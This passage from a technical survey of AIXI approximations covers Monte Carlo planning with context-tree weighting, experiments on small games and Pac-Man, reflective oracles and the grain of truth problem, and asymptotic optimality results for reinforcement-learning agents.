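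1. **Selection.** Starting from the current history, the algorithm moves down the existing tree. It chooses actions by the rule below and samples each percept from the CTW mixture.
2. **Expansion.** When the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, the algorithm adds it.
3. **Simulation.** From there, it chooses random actions and samples percepts until it has looked m cycles ahead.
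4. **Update.** For every history in the tree that the simulation passed through, it adds the reward collected from that point on to the running average.

During selection, the algorithm first tries every action once. After that, it takes the action a with the highest score

V(ha) / (m · (β − α)) + C · √(log T(h) / T(ha)).

V(ha) is the average reward from earlier simulations that took action a after the history h, T counts visits, m is the number of cycles left in the plan, and α and β are the lowest and highest possible rewards. Dividing by m · (β − α) puts the averages on a common scale. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant C determines how strongly.

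Suppose the search has visited h 100 times. It went left 90 times with a scaled average of 0.6 and right 10 times with an average of 0.5. With C = 1, the scores are 0.83 for left and 1.18 for right, so it goes right next. With C = 0.1, they are 0.62 and 0.57, so it goes left.

The mixture also learns from the simulated percepts, because a Bayesian planner's beliefs should change along each imagined future. After each simulation, the program removes these percepts from the counts. The search can stop at any time, and the agent then takes the action with the highest average reward across simulations.

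### What the theory guarantees

Kocsis and Szepesvári's theorem about UCT implies that, as the number of simulations grows, the estimated values converge with probability 1 to the best m-cycle values under the mixture, and the probability of choosing a suboptimal action tends to zero. However, the random actions in the simulation phase influence the estimates until the search tree is complete, so the theorem doesn't imply that 500 simulations are enough.

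The learning guarantee is that the total expected squared error of the predictions grows only logarithmically with time in environments where a fixed set of suffix trees of depth at most D gives the correct probabilities. For an agent with two actions and a one-bit reward whose probability depends only on the latest action, the bound on this error with D = 1 is about 7.6 over the first million cycles, and it rises by about 1.2 each time the history becomes ten times longer. The speed prior S_Kt also has a logarithmic bound, but it covers every environment that a program can estimate in polynomial time.

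Veness and colleagues also bound the error in the value of any policy. For the same example and plans of 4 cycles, the bound implies a root-mean-square error of about 0.05 over a million cycles, on a scale from 0 to 4.

Neither result implies that the agent acts well. To argue that it does, Veness and colleagues use a theorem about environments that have no traps and whose probabilities never change and depend only on the last n cycles. In these environments, the average reward of an agent that plans to the end of its life approaches the optimum as its lifetime grows. They admit that applying the theorem to their agent isn't completely rigorous, because the theorem requires a countable class of models and the KT estimator covers a continuum of probabilities.

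The implemented agent also differs from the one in the theorem because it plans only 2 to 12 cycles ahead. It therefore assigns no value to information that becomes useful only after that, so Veness and colleagues make it explore by choosing random actions with a probability that declines over time, a rule AIXI does not need. In noughts and crosses, this probability is still about 61% after 500,000 cycles.

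Many simple environments require large suffix trees. Suppose the reward repeats an observation bit from 20 places earlier, and the bits in between are random. A short program can express this rule, but a suffix tree must split on the 19 more recent bits before it reaches the 20th, so it needs 2^20 leaves. The agent has to learn the rule separately in about a million contexts. Veness and colleagues write that their agent could not realistically cope with images or sound.

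### Experiments on small games

The test problems were mostly standard ones with hidden information. In Tiger, the agent can open one of two doors, with a tiger behind one (−100) and gold behind the other (+10), or listen for the tiger (−1), which gives the right answer 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, the gold is worth 30, but the agent hears the tiger only while sitting and can open a door only after standing up. The 1D Maze and the 4 × 4 Grid give the same observation in every position. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the opponent plays an optimal strategy.

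The agent first learned with exploration switched on. Veness and colleagues then switched exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table lists the resources that were enough for optimal or nearly optimal play. The last column gives the reward with a simpler planner that tries each first action many times and assumes random actions afterwards.

| Problem | Depth D | Horizon m | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision | Average reward | With simpler planner |
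|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D Maze | 32 | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese Maze | 96 | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 96 | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 96 | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 Grid | 96 | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 64 | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
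| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 32 | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 42 | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Some of these scores are easy to compare with the optimum. In Kuhn poker, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056. In Tiger, the best strategy is to listen until one side is two reports ahead, which earns about 1.08 per cycle if the game restarts whenever the agent opens a door. The agent's 1.12 is slightly higher only because 5,000 cycles are a small sample. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until rock beats it, then win with paper, for an average of 0.25. The agent reached this score, which requires accepting a loss to set up a certain win.

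The simpler planner failed badly only on Extended Tiger, where it scored close to −1 per cycle, the reward for listening. This planner assumes random actions after the first one, so standing up appears dangerous because the agent might then open the wrong door. On most other problems, the two planners did about equally well. Veness and colleagues conclude that an accurate model mattered more in these problems than planning several steps ahead, so the experiments are a better test of CTW than of ρUCT.

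The agent also matched or outperformed two earlier learning methods on all eight problems. U-Tree, from 1996, uses statistical tests to grow a decision tree over histories. It did well on most problems, but the tests were so slow that it completed only about 50,000 cycles in two days of computation. Active-LZ, which builds on a compression algorithm, is proven to become optimal eventually but learned much more slowly. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) report in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* that an earlier version of their agent played rock-paper-scissors optimally within a million cycles, while the published results for Active-LZ were still suboptimal after 100 million.

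These comparisons have limits. Veness and colleagues wrote the U-Tree program themselves because no reference version was available, although they tuned it for each problem. They also chose their own agent's D, m and exploration schedule separately for each problem, whereas a general agent would have to use the same settings for all of them.

### Partially observable Pac-Man

The largest test was a version of Pac-Man with about 10^60 possible states. The agent doesn't know the maze's layout. It observes 16 bits per cycle, which encode adjacent walls, any ghosts or food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill is active. It loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 for being caught, and gains 10 for each pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

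With D = 96, m = 4 and 500 simulations per move, the agent's score improved with more experience and more search. Nobody knows the best possible score, so it is unclear how close the agent came to optimal play. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes moved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight.

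The settings probably explain the erratic moves. One cycle of Pac-Man takes 26 bits, so a 96-bit context covers less than four cycles, and the agent also plans only four cycles ahead. In an empty corridor, it cannot remember where it came from or plan far enough ahead to reach a reward.

### Larger and changing classes of models

Later researchers kept the exact mixture but enlarged the class of models. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) replaces recent bits with logical statements about the history. A node of the tree can then test any property a designer can express, such as whether the infection rate rose over the last ten steps. In the example with the bit from 20 places earlier, a single split on the right statement replaces 2^20 leaves. The planner is again ρUCT, so the change affects only the approximation of the prior.

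Their agent, Φ-AIXI-CTW, needs someone to supply the statements. A selection procedure then keeps those that help predict rewards. On four small problems, the agent did at least as well as U-Tree and a second decision-tree method. The main test was a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people, where the agent could vaccinate or quarantine groups, or do nothing. The agent started with 1,489 candidate statements and learned to end the epidemic early, while neither of the other methods improved.

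The agent's success depended on how its statements were selected. It did not improve at all when they were chosen by random forests, a standard method. Even with good statements, Yang-Zhao and colleagues say, its behaviour was clearly not optimal, except possibly in one experiment. For example, it never learned that vaccinating the same person more than twice has no further effect, because none of its statements captured this.

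In these agents, the class of models is fixed before learning ends, and no amount of data can make up for the lack of a good model in the class. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) presents DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent that lets a human operator add new models while it is running. It treats a new model as if its past predictions had been exactly as good as those of the agent's mixture.

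Suppose the initial weights of the old models add up to 1, and a new model is added with an initial weight of 1/4. In the simplest version of the rule, the new model immediately gets 1/5 of the total weight, however long the agent has been running. If it then assigns each observed reward twice the probability that the old models do, its odds against them start at 1 to 4, double every cycle, and reach 256 to 1 after ten cycles.

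DynamicHedgeAIXI also simplifies planning. Each model has its own policy and estimates the value of each action as if that model were correct, and the agent takes the action with the highest weighted average value. This takes much less computation than a search over the whole mixture, but it ignores the value of actions that would reveal which model is correct. Yang-Zhao and colleagues prove that the agent's values converge relative to the best available sequence of models, and report that it adapted quickly to useful new models in several tests, including epidemic control.

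### Neural networks trained on random programs

A different approach is to train a neural network to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) run random programs on a universal machine and train networks to predict the output symbol by symbol. Limiting the programs to L bits and s steps, and the output to n symbols, gives a computable version of M that approaches M as all three limits grow. The networks only predict and do not choose actions.

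The method works because of its training loss, which is −log p when the network gives the correct next symbol probability p. If a prior selects the program behind each sequence, the predictor with the lowest expected loss is the mixture of all programs weighted by that prior. The network learns to produce the mixture's predictions directly from the symbols it has seen, without explicitly calculating posterior weights. Grau-Moya and colleagues' proof of convergence to the computable prior assumes that the network can represent the mixture and that training finds it, which they call unrealistic.

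Most random programs produce nothing of interest. Choosing programs from a different distribution raised the share of interesting ones by a factor of 137. Under mild conditions, the resulting prior is still universal, because it equals Solomonoff's prior for some other universal machine.

Nobody can compute M, so it is hard to measure how close a trained network comes to it. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore also trained networks on data from random suffix trees, for which CTW is the optimal predictor. On 6,000 test sequences of 256 symbols, with trees up to depth 24, the largest Transformers (the design behind current language models) and LSTMs (an older design that processes symbols one at a time) matched CTW. Larger networks did better, and large Transformers trained on random programs also did well on other tasks. The match shows that a network can learn to imitate an exact mixture,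 though over a far simpler class than all programs.

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate what happens when the imitation is slightly imperfect. Let η be the network's expected extra loss in bits, compared with the exact mixture, over an entire sequence drawn from that mixture. In an environment with prior weight w, the network's total expected squared error is then at most about

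1.1 · (log₂(1/w) + η/w).

The first term is of the same order as the bound for the exact mixture. The second can be much larger, and Li and Teng show that it is unavoidable. Suppose η = 0.01 and a deterministic environment begins with a string that has probability 2^(−20) under the mixture. After this string, a network could assign probability ½ to each symbol for the next 10,485 predictions. The extra loss stays below 0.01 bits because the string is so rare under the mixture. But the string always occurs in this environment, and each of these predictions adds ½ to the squared error, summed over both symbols. The total is more than 5,200. If w is also 2^(−20), the bound for the exact mixture is about 14.

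The additional error is only of order η when averaged over all environments according to their prior weights. A network can therefore do well on typical test data and still fail in a rare environment that the exact mixture would learn quickly. If no environment is more than C times as likely in use as it was in training, the error is of order log C + C · η. Li and Teng see this as a reason to generate extra training data for rare but important tasks. Their results concern prediction, where the environment alone determines which sequences occur, but an agent's actions can also lead it into histories that were rare in training.

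## Reflective oracles: a model class that contains its own optimal predictor

The agents in the last section are fast because they use a smaller class of models. Even so, a predictor that learns every source in a class usually needs more computation than the sources themselves. An agent that relies on such a predictor has no hypothesis that describes a second agent of the same kind in its environment. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines a randomised oracle that solves this problem.

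### Why a stronger oracle does not help

A halting oracle would make M's predictions computable. However, programs that can consult a halting oracle also generate new sources, and by the diagonal argument no such program can learn all of them. An optimal predictor for this larger class needs a stronger oracle, one that decides halting for programs that already have a halting oracle, and the same problem then arises for programs that can consult the stronger oracle. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that this mismatch between the predictor and the class it predicts remains for every deterministic oracle.

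Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate the same difficulty with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails; the first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that runs the other's program to predict its choice, neither ever finishes. A halting oracle lets a program predict ordinary programs but not, in general, an opponent that uses the same oracle.

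No deterministic choice is stable here. If the second player predicted heads, it would show tails, and the first player would then prefer tails. The game-theoretic solution is for both players to choose heads or tails with probability ½ each. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Reflective oracles use the same kind of randomness to answer questions that have no consistent deterministic answer.

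### Queries and the reflective condition

Let T be a program that can flip coins and consult an oracle O. Given a history x of bits, T outputs 1 with probability P₁ and 0 with probability P₀, and otherwise runs forever. The query (T, x, p) means "Is P₁ greater than p?", where p is a rational number between 0 and 1. The oracle replies 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its replies may be random and are independent of each other.

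T may itself consult O, so the replies must be consistent with the behaviour they cause. O is reflective if for every T and x there is a number q with

P₁ ≤ q ≤ 1 − P₀

such that O replies 1 whenever p < q and 0 whenever p > q. At p = q the reply may be random, with any probabilities.

If T always halts, q equals P₁, so the reply is true at every threshold except P₁. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever, q can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses this version of the definition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) allows random replies at any threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 in this example.

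### The program that does the opposite

A program can obtain its own code, so it can query O about itself. Let T be a program that does this at threshold ½ and outputs the opposite of O's reply. If O replies 1 with probability a, then T outputs 1 with probability P₁ = 1 − a.

- If P₁ were above ½, O would have to reply 1 every time. Then a = 1 and P₁ = 0, which is a contradiction.
- If P₁ were below ½, O would have to reply 0 every time. Then a = 0 and P₁ = 1, which is also a contradiction.
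- If P₁ = ½, then a = ½, and the definition allows a random reply at exactly this threshold.

So every reflective oracle answers this query with a fair coin flip. If T uses the threshold 0.3 instead, the same reasoning gives P₁ = 0.3 and a = 0.7.

A program that queries O many times and outputs the opposite of the majority answer does not create a paradox either. Suppose a program makes a limited number of queries about itself at threshold ½, and O answers 1 to each with probability a. The program then outputs 1 with probability f(a), where f is continuous. If f(1) ≥ ½, then a = 1 is consistent, and if f(0) ≤ ½, then a = 0 is. Otherwise f(0) > ½ > f(1), so some a in between gives f(a) = ½ and is consistent. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that a single oracle can be consistent for all programs and thresholds.

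Several answers may be consistent. For example, if T outputs O's reply, then a = 0, a = ½ and a = 1 all satisfy the definition, so there are many reflective oracles.

### Turning semimeasures into measures

The number q also repairs the loss of probability that makes M only a semimeasure. The completion of T is the measure that assigns probability q to a 1 and 1 − q to a 0. These add up to 1, and each is at least the probability that T outputs that bit.

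A program with access to O can find q by binary search. If q = 0.6, the replies at thresholds 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 are 1, 0 and 0, which place q between 0.5 and 0.625. Twenty queries determine q to within a millionth. If a threshold equals q, the reply may be random, but the search still converges to q. The search never runs T, so it works even if T runs forever.

Solomonoff's normalisation would rescale the probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.625 and 0.375. The oracle instead divides the missing 0.2 between the two outcomes in any way that keeps its answers consistent. This completion works for every program, so every entry in a list of all programs with access to O defines a measure. No program can list all the ordinary computable measures without also including candidates that are not measures.

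### The optimal predictor

If a mixture of all completed measures ν has computable weights w(ν) that add up to 1, a program with access to O can compute the mixture's predictions, so the mixture belongs to the class it mixes. Weights of the form 2^(−K(ν)) are harder to handle because a program can only approximate them from below.

Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program Q that refers to its own completion, written ξ_O here. After the history x, Q outputs the bit b with probability

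Σ w(ν) · ν(xb) / ξ_O(x), summed over all completed measures ν.

Q can compute the denominator to any accuracy by binary search, without running itself. Only the estimate of the numerator keeps rising, whereas both estimates rise in M's predictions. Q can therefore approximate the ratio from below, which is enough for a program to output a bit with that probability.

Completion never lowers a probability, so ξ_O(b | x) is at least the expression above. Multiplying by ξ_O(x) gives

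ξ_O(xb) ≥ Σ w(ν) · ν(xb).

ξ_O therefore dominates every measure in the class and is itself a member. Solomonoff's convergence bound carries over, with K(μ) now the length of a program that may consult O.

The diagonal argument fails here because any program built to contradict ξ_O's predictions becomes random. Suppose D queries O about Q at threshold ½ and outputs the opposite of the reply. Whenever ξ_O predicts a 1 with a probability other than ½, D always outputs the less probable bit. Each such prediction adds more than one bit to ξ_O's logarithmic loss relative to D's, but dominance limits the total expected extra loss to log₂(1/w(D)). If D has weight 2^(−100), ξ_O makes fewer than 100 such predictions on average. In all other cycles, ξ_O predicts a 1 with probability exactly ½, and O's random reply determines the next bit.

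### Approximating a reflective oracle

The fixed-point proof shows only that reflective oracles exist. Leike and colleagues give a search method that converges to one, so this oracle is limit computable. The method builds the oracle in levels from a fixed list of all queries.

A partial oracle of level k answers only the first k queries, with reply probabilities that are multiples of 2^(−k). A program consulting it runs for at most k steps and stops if it makes a query outside those k. The probability of each of the two possible replies is reduced by 2^(−k−1) to allow for rounding errors, and the program stops if it receives neither reply. The resulting output probabilities are therefore lower bounds.

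A partial oracle passes the test for a query (T, x, p) if it meets two conditions:

- If the lower bound for the output 1 exceeds p, the oracle replies 1 with certainty.
- If the lower bound for the output 0 exceeds 1 − p, the oracle replies 0 with certainty.

An ordinary program can check this in finite time. The search extends a partial oracle to the next level by adding one query and changing each earlier reply probability by at most 2^(−k−1). It backtracks if no extension passes the check.

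For example, suppose the first query is about the program that does the opposite, which needs five steps to produce output. At level 1, the possible values of a are 0, ½ and 1, and all three pass because the program has not yet output anything. A search that starts at 0 can raise a by at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 15/32 by level 5. The oracle then replies 0 with probability at least 1 − 15/32 − 1/64 = 33/64. The program therefore outputs 1 with probability above ½, which would require a to be 1, so every extension of 0 fails by level 5. Every extension of 1 fails in the same way, so the search settles on ½.

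In general, rounding a true reflective oracle gives partial oracles that pass at every level, so there is always a path for the search to find. Each level has only finitely many candidates, so the search backtracks to it only finitely often. After the last such change, the reply probabilities in a level-k oracle change by at most 2^(−k) in total, and they converge to a reflective oracle. The number of candidates at level k is (2^k + 1)^k, which is 3 at level 1 and about 10^30 at level 10. (Both papers count two at level 1, which does not affect the proof.)

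This proof requires that each program's conditional output probabilities can be approximated from below, so the class starts from programs that output one symbol at a time. Hutter's class does not meet this requirement.

No computable function gives a level by which the replies are accurate. A candidate may pass a million levels and then fail when a slow program produces its output. If there were a computable bound on the error, O would be computable. A program could then calculate how likely O is to reply 1 to a query about that program, and do the opposite. Its output would be deterministic, which would lead to the same contradiction as before.

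The same reasoning shows that a limit-computable reflective oracle cannot decide the halting problem. A halting oracle makes every limit-computable function computable, so if the reflective oracle could decide halting, a program with access to it could compute all of the oracle's reply probabilities. The program could then contradict the oracle's reply to a query about that program.

### Reflective AIXI

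Reflective AIXI applies the same idea to environments that respond to actions. Wyeth and colleagues credit Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor with extending reflective oracles to sequential decisions in 2015. The agent is optimal in a mixture over all environments that programs with access to O can generate, after these environments are completed into measures. For any reflective oracle, this class contains every computable environment that is a measure. The mixture is also a measure, so it makes no difference whether the agent uses the recursive or the iterative value.

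With a computable discount function, a program with access to O can compute the value of every action to any accuracy. It can then use O to deal with ties. Suppose "left" is worth V(left) and "right" is worth V(right), both between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a program E that outputs 1 with probability

½ + ½ · (V(left) − V(right)).

The agent queries O about E at threshold ½ and goes left if O returns 1. If left has value 0.50 and right has value 0.40, E outputs 1 with probability 0.55, so O certainly returns 1. If the values are equal, O may answer randomly, but either action is then optimal. With more than two actions, the agent compares the best one so far with each remaining action in turn.

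E can sample its output without computing the required probability exactly. Like the decoder for S_Kt, it can read coin flips as the binary digits of a number and stop once it has determined whether that number is below the required probability. This takes finite time with probability 1.

A program with access to O can therefore compute an exactly optimal policy, rather than only an ε-optimal one. Leike states this for every prior over the class, provided a program can approximate that prior from below.

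Since O can be limit computable, these results imply that reflective AIXI has a stochastic anytime algorithm. With two actions, the probability of going left is O's reply probability for one query. An ordinary program can run the search for a partial oracle, stop at any time and sample an action from the current probabilities. In this sense, reflective AIXI is more computable than AIXI, whose exactly optimal policy is only known to be in Δ3.

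The advantage is only that the allowance of ε is removed, because ε-optimal AIXI is also limit computable. Random actions alone would not remove this allowance for ordinary AIXI. The opponent from the earlier sections can keep "right" slightly better until a program's probability of going left falls below 0.4, then keep "left" better until it rises above 0.6, and so on. If the switching stops, the program keeps choosing the worse action with a probability of at least 0.4; otherwise, its probabilities do not converge.

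Reflective AIXI escapes this opponent because it uses a different prior. The opponent can produce only lower bounds on the probabilities of rewards, and O assigns the remaining probability. A program with access to O can then compute the values of the completed environment. The better result therefore comes from changing the class of environments, and it doesn't provide a way to find the original AIXI's actions.

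### The grain of truth problem

In matching pennies, let b be the probability that the second player shows heads. Showing heads is worth b to the first player, and showing tails is worth 1 − b. If both players choose by querying the same reflective oracle, the only consistent solution is for both to show heads with probability ½. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle.

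These players know each other's programs, but players who have to learn each other's strategies face the grain of truth problem. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each acts optimally given its beliefs and assigns positive prior probability, a grain of truth, to the others' actual strategies. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the optimal responses to beliefs about that class.

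Leike and colleagues describe a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects in every round. For each t, the class contains the strategy that cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. It also contains the strategy that never defects first. The best response to any belief about these strategies is also in the class. Adding tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, breaks this property.

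The class of all strategies computable with access to O has the property because it contains both its own optimal mixture and the optimal responses to that mixture. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who share O and use this mixture as their prior satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in any computable repeated game. They add that the 2016 paper, which two of them co-wrote, did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

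John Nachbar showed that several natural conditions on a class of strategies are incompatible. One of them requires that, for every random strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy always chooses actions to which the random one gives at least some fixed positive probability. The reflective class violates this condition because it contains a strategy that, in cycle t, queries O about program number t and does the opposite. Every deterministic program therefore eventually chooses an action that this strategy never takes.

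Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that players generally fail to converge if small random real numbers are added to their payoffs, because exact ties then have probability zero and rational players have no reason to randomise. The theorem about reflective oracles avoids this result because it covers only countably many games, so the oracle can adjust its completions to make the relevant actions tie exactly.

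If the players do not know the game either, a player that acts optimally given its beliefs may never try an action it considers dangerous, even if that action is the best one. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which each player draws an environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows an optimal policy for that environment over one effective horizon, and then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. These strategies are limit computable.

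Wyeth and colleagues' proof that Thompson sampling is computable with access to O covers only computable priors whose weights add up to 1. If the weights add up to less than 1, as weights of the form 2^(−K(ν)) do, the player may fail to draw any environment.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Each hypothesis describes an entire universe, including the agent, and the hypothesis class contains every computable universe. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, it can expect the copy to cooperate if it cooperates itself. If their priors contain a grain of truth, these agents converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds optimally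 to its own beliefs about the universe, including those about itself.

### Learning a rule that covers only some of the data

Including the optimal predictor in the class also improves pure prediction. M may never learn that every second bit repeats the previous one if the other bits are uncomputable. Kusum describes how Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed such a sequence in 2011 by using M's predictions to choose the uncomputable bits. They also proved that normalised M learns every deterministic computable rule of this kind.

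Kusum proves that ξ_O learns these rules too, by comparing it with a hypothesis ν that follows the rule for the repeated bits and copies the predictions of ξ_O for all other bits. A program with access to O can compute these predictions, so ν belongs to the class and ξ_O dominates ν. For M, the corresponding hypothesis may lie outside the class.

Suppose ν has weight 2^(−50). Then the ratio ν(x) / ξ_O(x) never exceeds 2^50. The two predictors assign the same probabilities to the unrestricted bits, so these cancel out of the ratio. Each correct repeated bit has probability 1 under ν, so the product of the probabilities that ξ_O gives to these bits is at least 2^(−50), however long the sequence becomes. At most 50 of those probabilities can be ½ or less, and at most 328 can be 0.9 or less.

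The same method works for rules that give only a range of probabilities. For example, a rule may say that the probability of rain after two dry days is between 0.2 and 0.4, and nothing about other days. Kusum calls this an incomplete model. The comparison hypothesis copies ξ_O but moves any prediction outside the range to its nearest end, so 0.1 becomes 0.2. If dₜ is the distance between the prediction of ξ_O and the permitted range in cycle t, then

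Σₜ E[dₜ²] ≤ ½ · (K + C) · ln 2,

where K is the length of a program for the rule and C is a constant. The bound holds for every source that obeys the rule, even an uncomputable one. If K + C is 100 bits, predictions are more than 0.1 outside the range at most about 3,500 times on average. This is the same limit that M achieves for a source with a complete 100-bit description.

Exact probabilities are a special case in which the two ends of the range are equal, so Kusum's theorem covers random rules as well as deterministic ones. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether normalised M can learn such random rules, and that question remains open.

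Kusum also proves that ξ_O is calibrated on every sequence. Suppose it forecasts rain with probability 0.7 on many days, but it rains on only 60% of them. A rival hypothesis that changes these forecasts to 0.6 would gain about 0.033 bits per forecast. If the rival has weight 2^(−100), dominance limits its total gain to 100 bits, so the error can persist for at most about 3,070 such forecasts. The formal result replaces a single forecast value with a weight that varies continuously over a range of forecasts, so that a program can compute the rival from approximate predictions.

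These proofs assume that the class contains every hypothesis a program can compute from the predictions of ξ_O. Dominance does not imply the converse, that every hypothesis in the class is computable from those predictions. Kusum shows that two measures can agree to within a factor of 2 on every string even though no program can compute one from the other.

Kusum therefore constructs another optimal predictor, which stores the other hypotheses in some of its own predictions. It uses the histories 0, 10, 110 and so on, each of which encodes a hypothesis and a question about the probability p that the hypothesis gives to a particular next bit being 1. After that history, the new predictor predicts a 1 with probability ⅓ + p/3. For p = 0.6, this is about 0.533, and anyone who knows the encoding can recover p. A sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so no string's probability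 falls below a third of its value under ξ_O. The class consists of exactly the hypotheses that programs can compute from the new predictor's predictions. It is not known whether the same is true of ξ_O.

### The choice of oracle

Like M, the optimal predictor depends on the choice of universal machine, but it also depends on the oracle. Suppose two agents each choose left or right, and each receives a reward of 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise. One reflective oracle makes both choose left, and another makes both choose right. A third makes both choose at random, so they earn only ½ on average. All three are consistent because in each case both agents respond optimally to each other.

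The choice of reflective oracle also affects which sources the class contains. If a program never produces output, an oracle can complete it to any measure. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that every measure is computable with some reflective oracle, although no single oracle works for all of them. An oracle that encodes the answers to the halting problem in such a completion is also possible, but it is not limit computable. The class contains every computable measure whichever reflective oracle is used. Wyeth and colleagues ask whether any other measure also belongs to the class for every reflective oracle.

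In games, the players must also share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. They consider it more natural for a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment.

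## Which guarantees survive, and what an uncomputable ideal is for

AIXI learns the value of its own policy, and an agent with the speed prior S_Kt does so on average, but either agent may never find a better policy. A stronger guarantee is that an agent eventually acts as well as one that knows its environment. No computable agent can do this in every computable environment, and AIXI does not do it either.

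### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this guarantee. Suppose a policy π has produced the history h in an environment μ. Its loss is then V\*(h) − V^π(h), the best value still available minus the value of continuing with π. The policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if its loss tends to zero in each of them, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average loss over all cycles so far tends to zero in each. An agent that loses 0.3 in every cycle whose number is a square, and nothing otherwise, meets only the weak standard. There are 1,000 squares among the first million cycles, so its average loss by then is 0.0003.

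Both versions count only the value still available. An agent that enters a trap where every reward is 0 has no loss from then on, because no policy could do better. Lattimore and Hutter consider this unavoidable for agents that must learn in environments with traps.

No computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. As in the proof that AIXI is uncomputable, an environment can simulate the policy. If it gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from the simulated one, the policy never receives any reward, although a value of 1 is always available.

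Lattimore and Hutter left open whether access to random numbers would help, but thought it unlikely. A small change to their environment, not in their paper, shows that such access does not help an agent whose program flips new coins in every cycle. If there are two actions, the environment can estimate the agent's probability of taking each one to within 0.05 and reward only the action with the lower estimate. The agent's true probability of taking that action is at most 0.55, so its value never exceeds 0.55, although a value of 1 is achievable.

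For computable discount functions, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal, even if it is uncomputable. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of ½, "down" always gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going down three times in a row lowers the agent's value by about 0.14, so a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must stop doing this after some cycle T. A second environment is identical except that, after cycle T, the third "down" in a row gives a reward of 1, and so does every later "down". The agent never discovers this reward and earns at most ½, while going down forever is worth 0.81.

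A randomised agent can escape this argument. Suppose it goes down in cycle t with probability t^(−1/3). The expected loss from these actions tends to zero, but the probability of three in a row starting in cycle t is about 1/t. These probabilities sum to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent tests for the hidden reward infinitely often. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. With probability 1, its value approaches the optimum in every computable environment, deterministic or random, if its horizon is bounded. Like every agent with this property, it is not computable.

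Some discount functions rule out weak optimality too. With γ(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), half of the remaining weight in cycle t lies beyond cycle 2t, so a hidden reward that appears only after the agent has chosen "down" from cycle t to cycle 2t is still worth finding. But an agent that keeps looking for such rewards searches in so many cycles that its average loss never tends to zero.

With geometric discounting, weakly optimal agents do exist. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that searches a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. In cycle t, it also starts a burst of about log t random actions with probability 1/t. It explores in only about 100 of the first million cycles, but the bursts grow without limit, so they eventually cover any fixed horizon. No program can produce the list, so this agent is not computable either.

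### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal, and Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. His result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. As Lattimore and Hutter explain, the key to the proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

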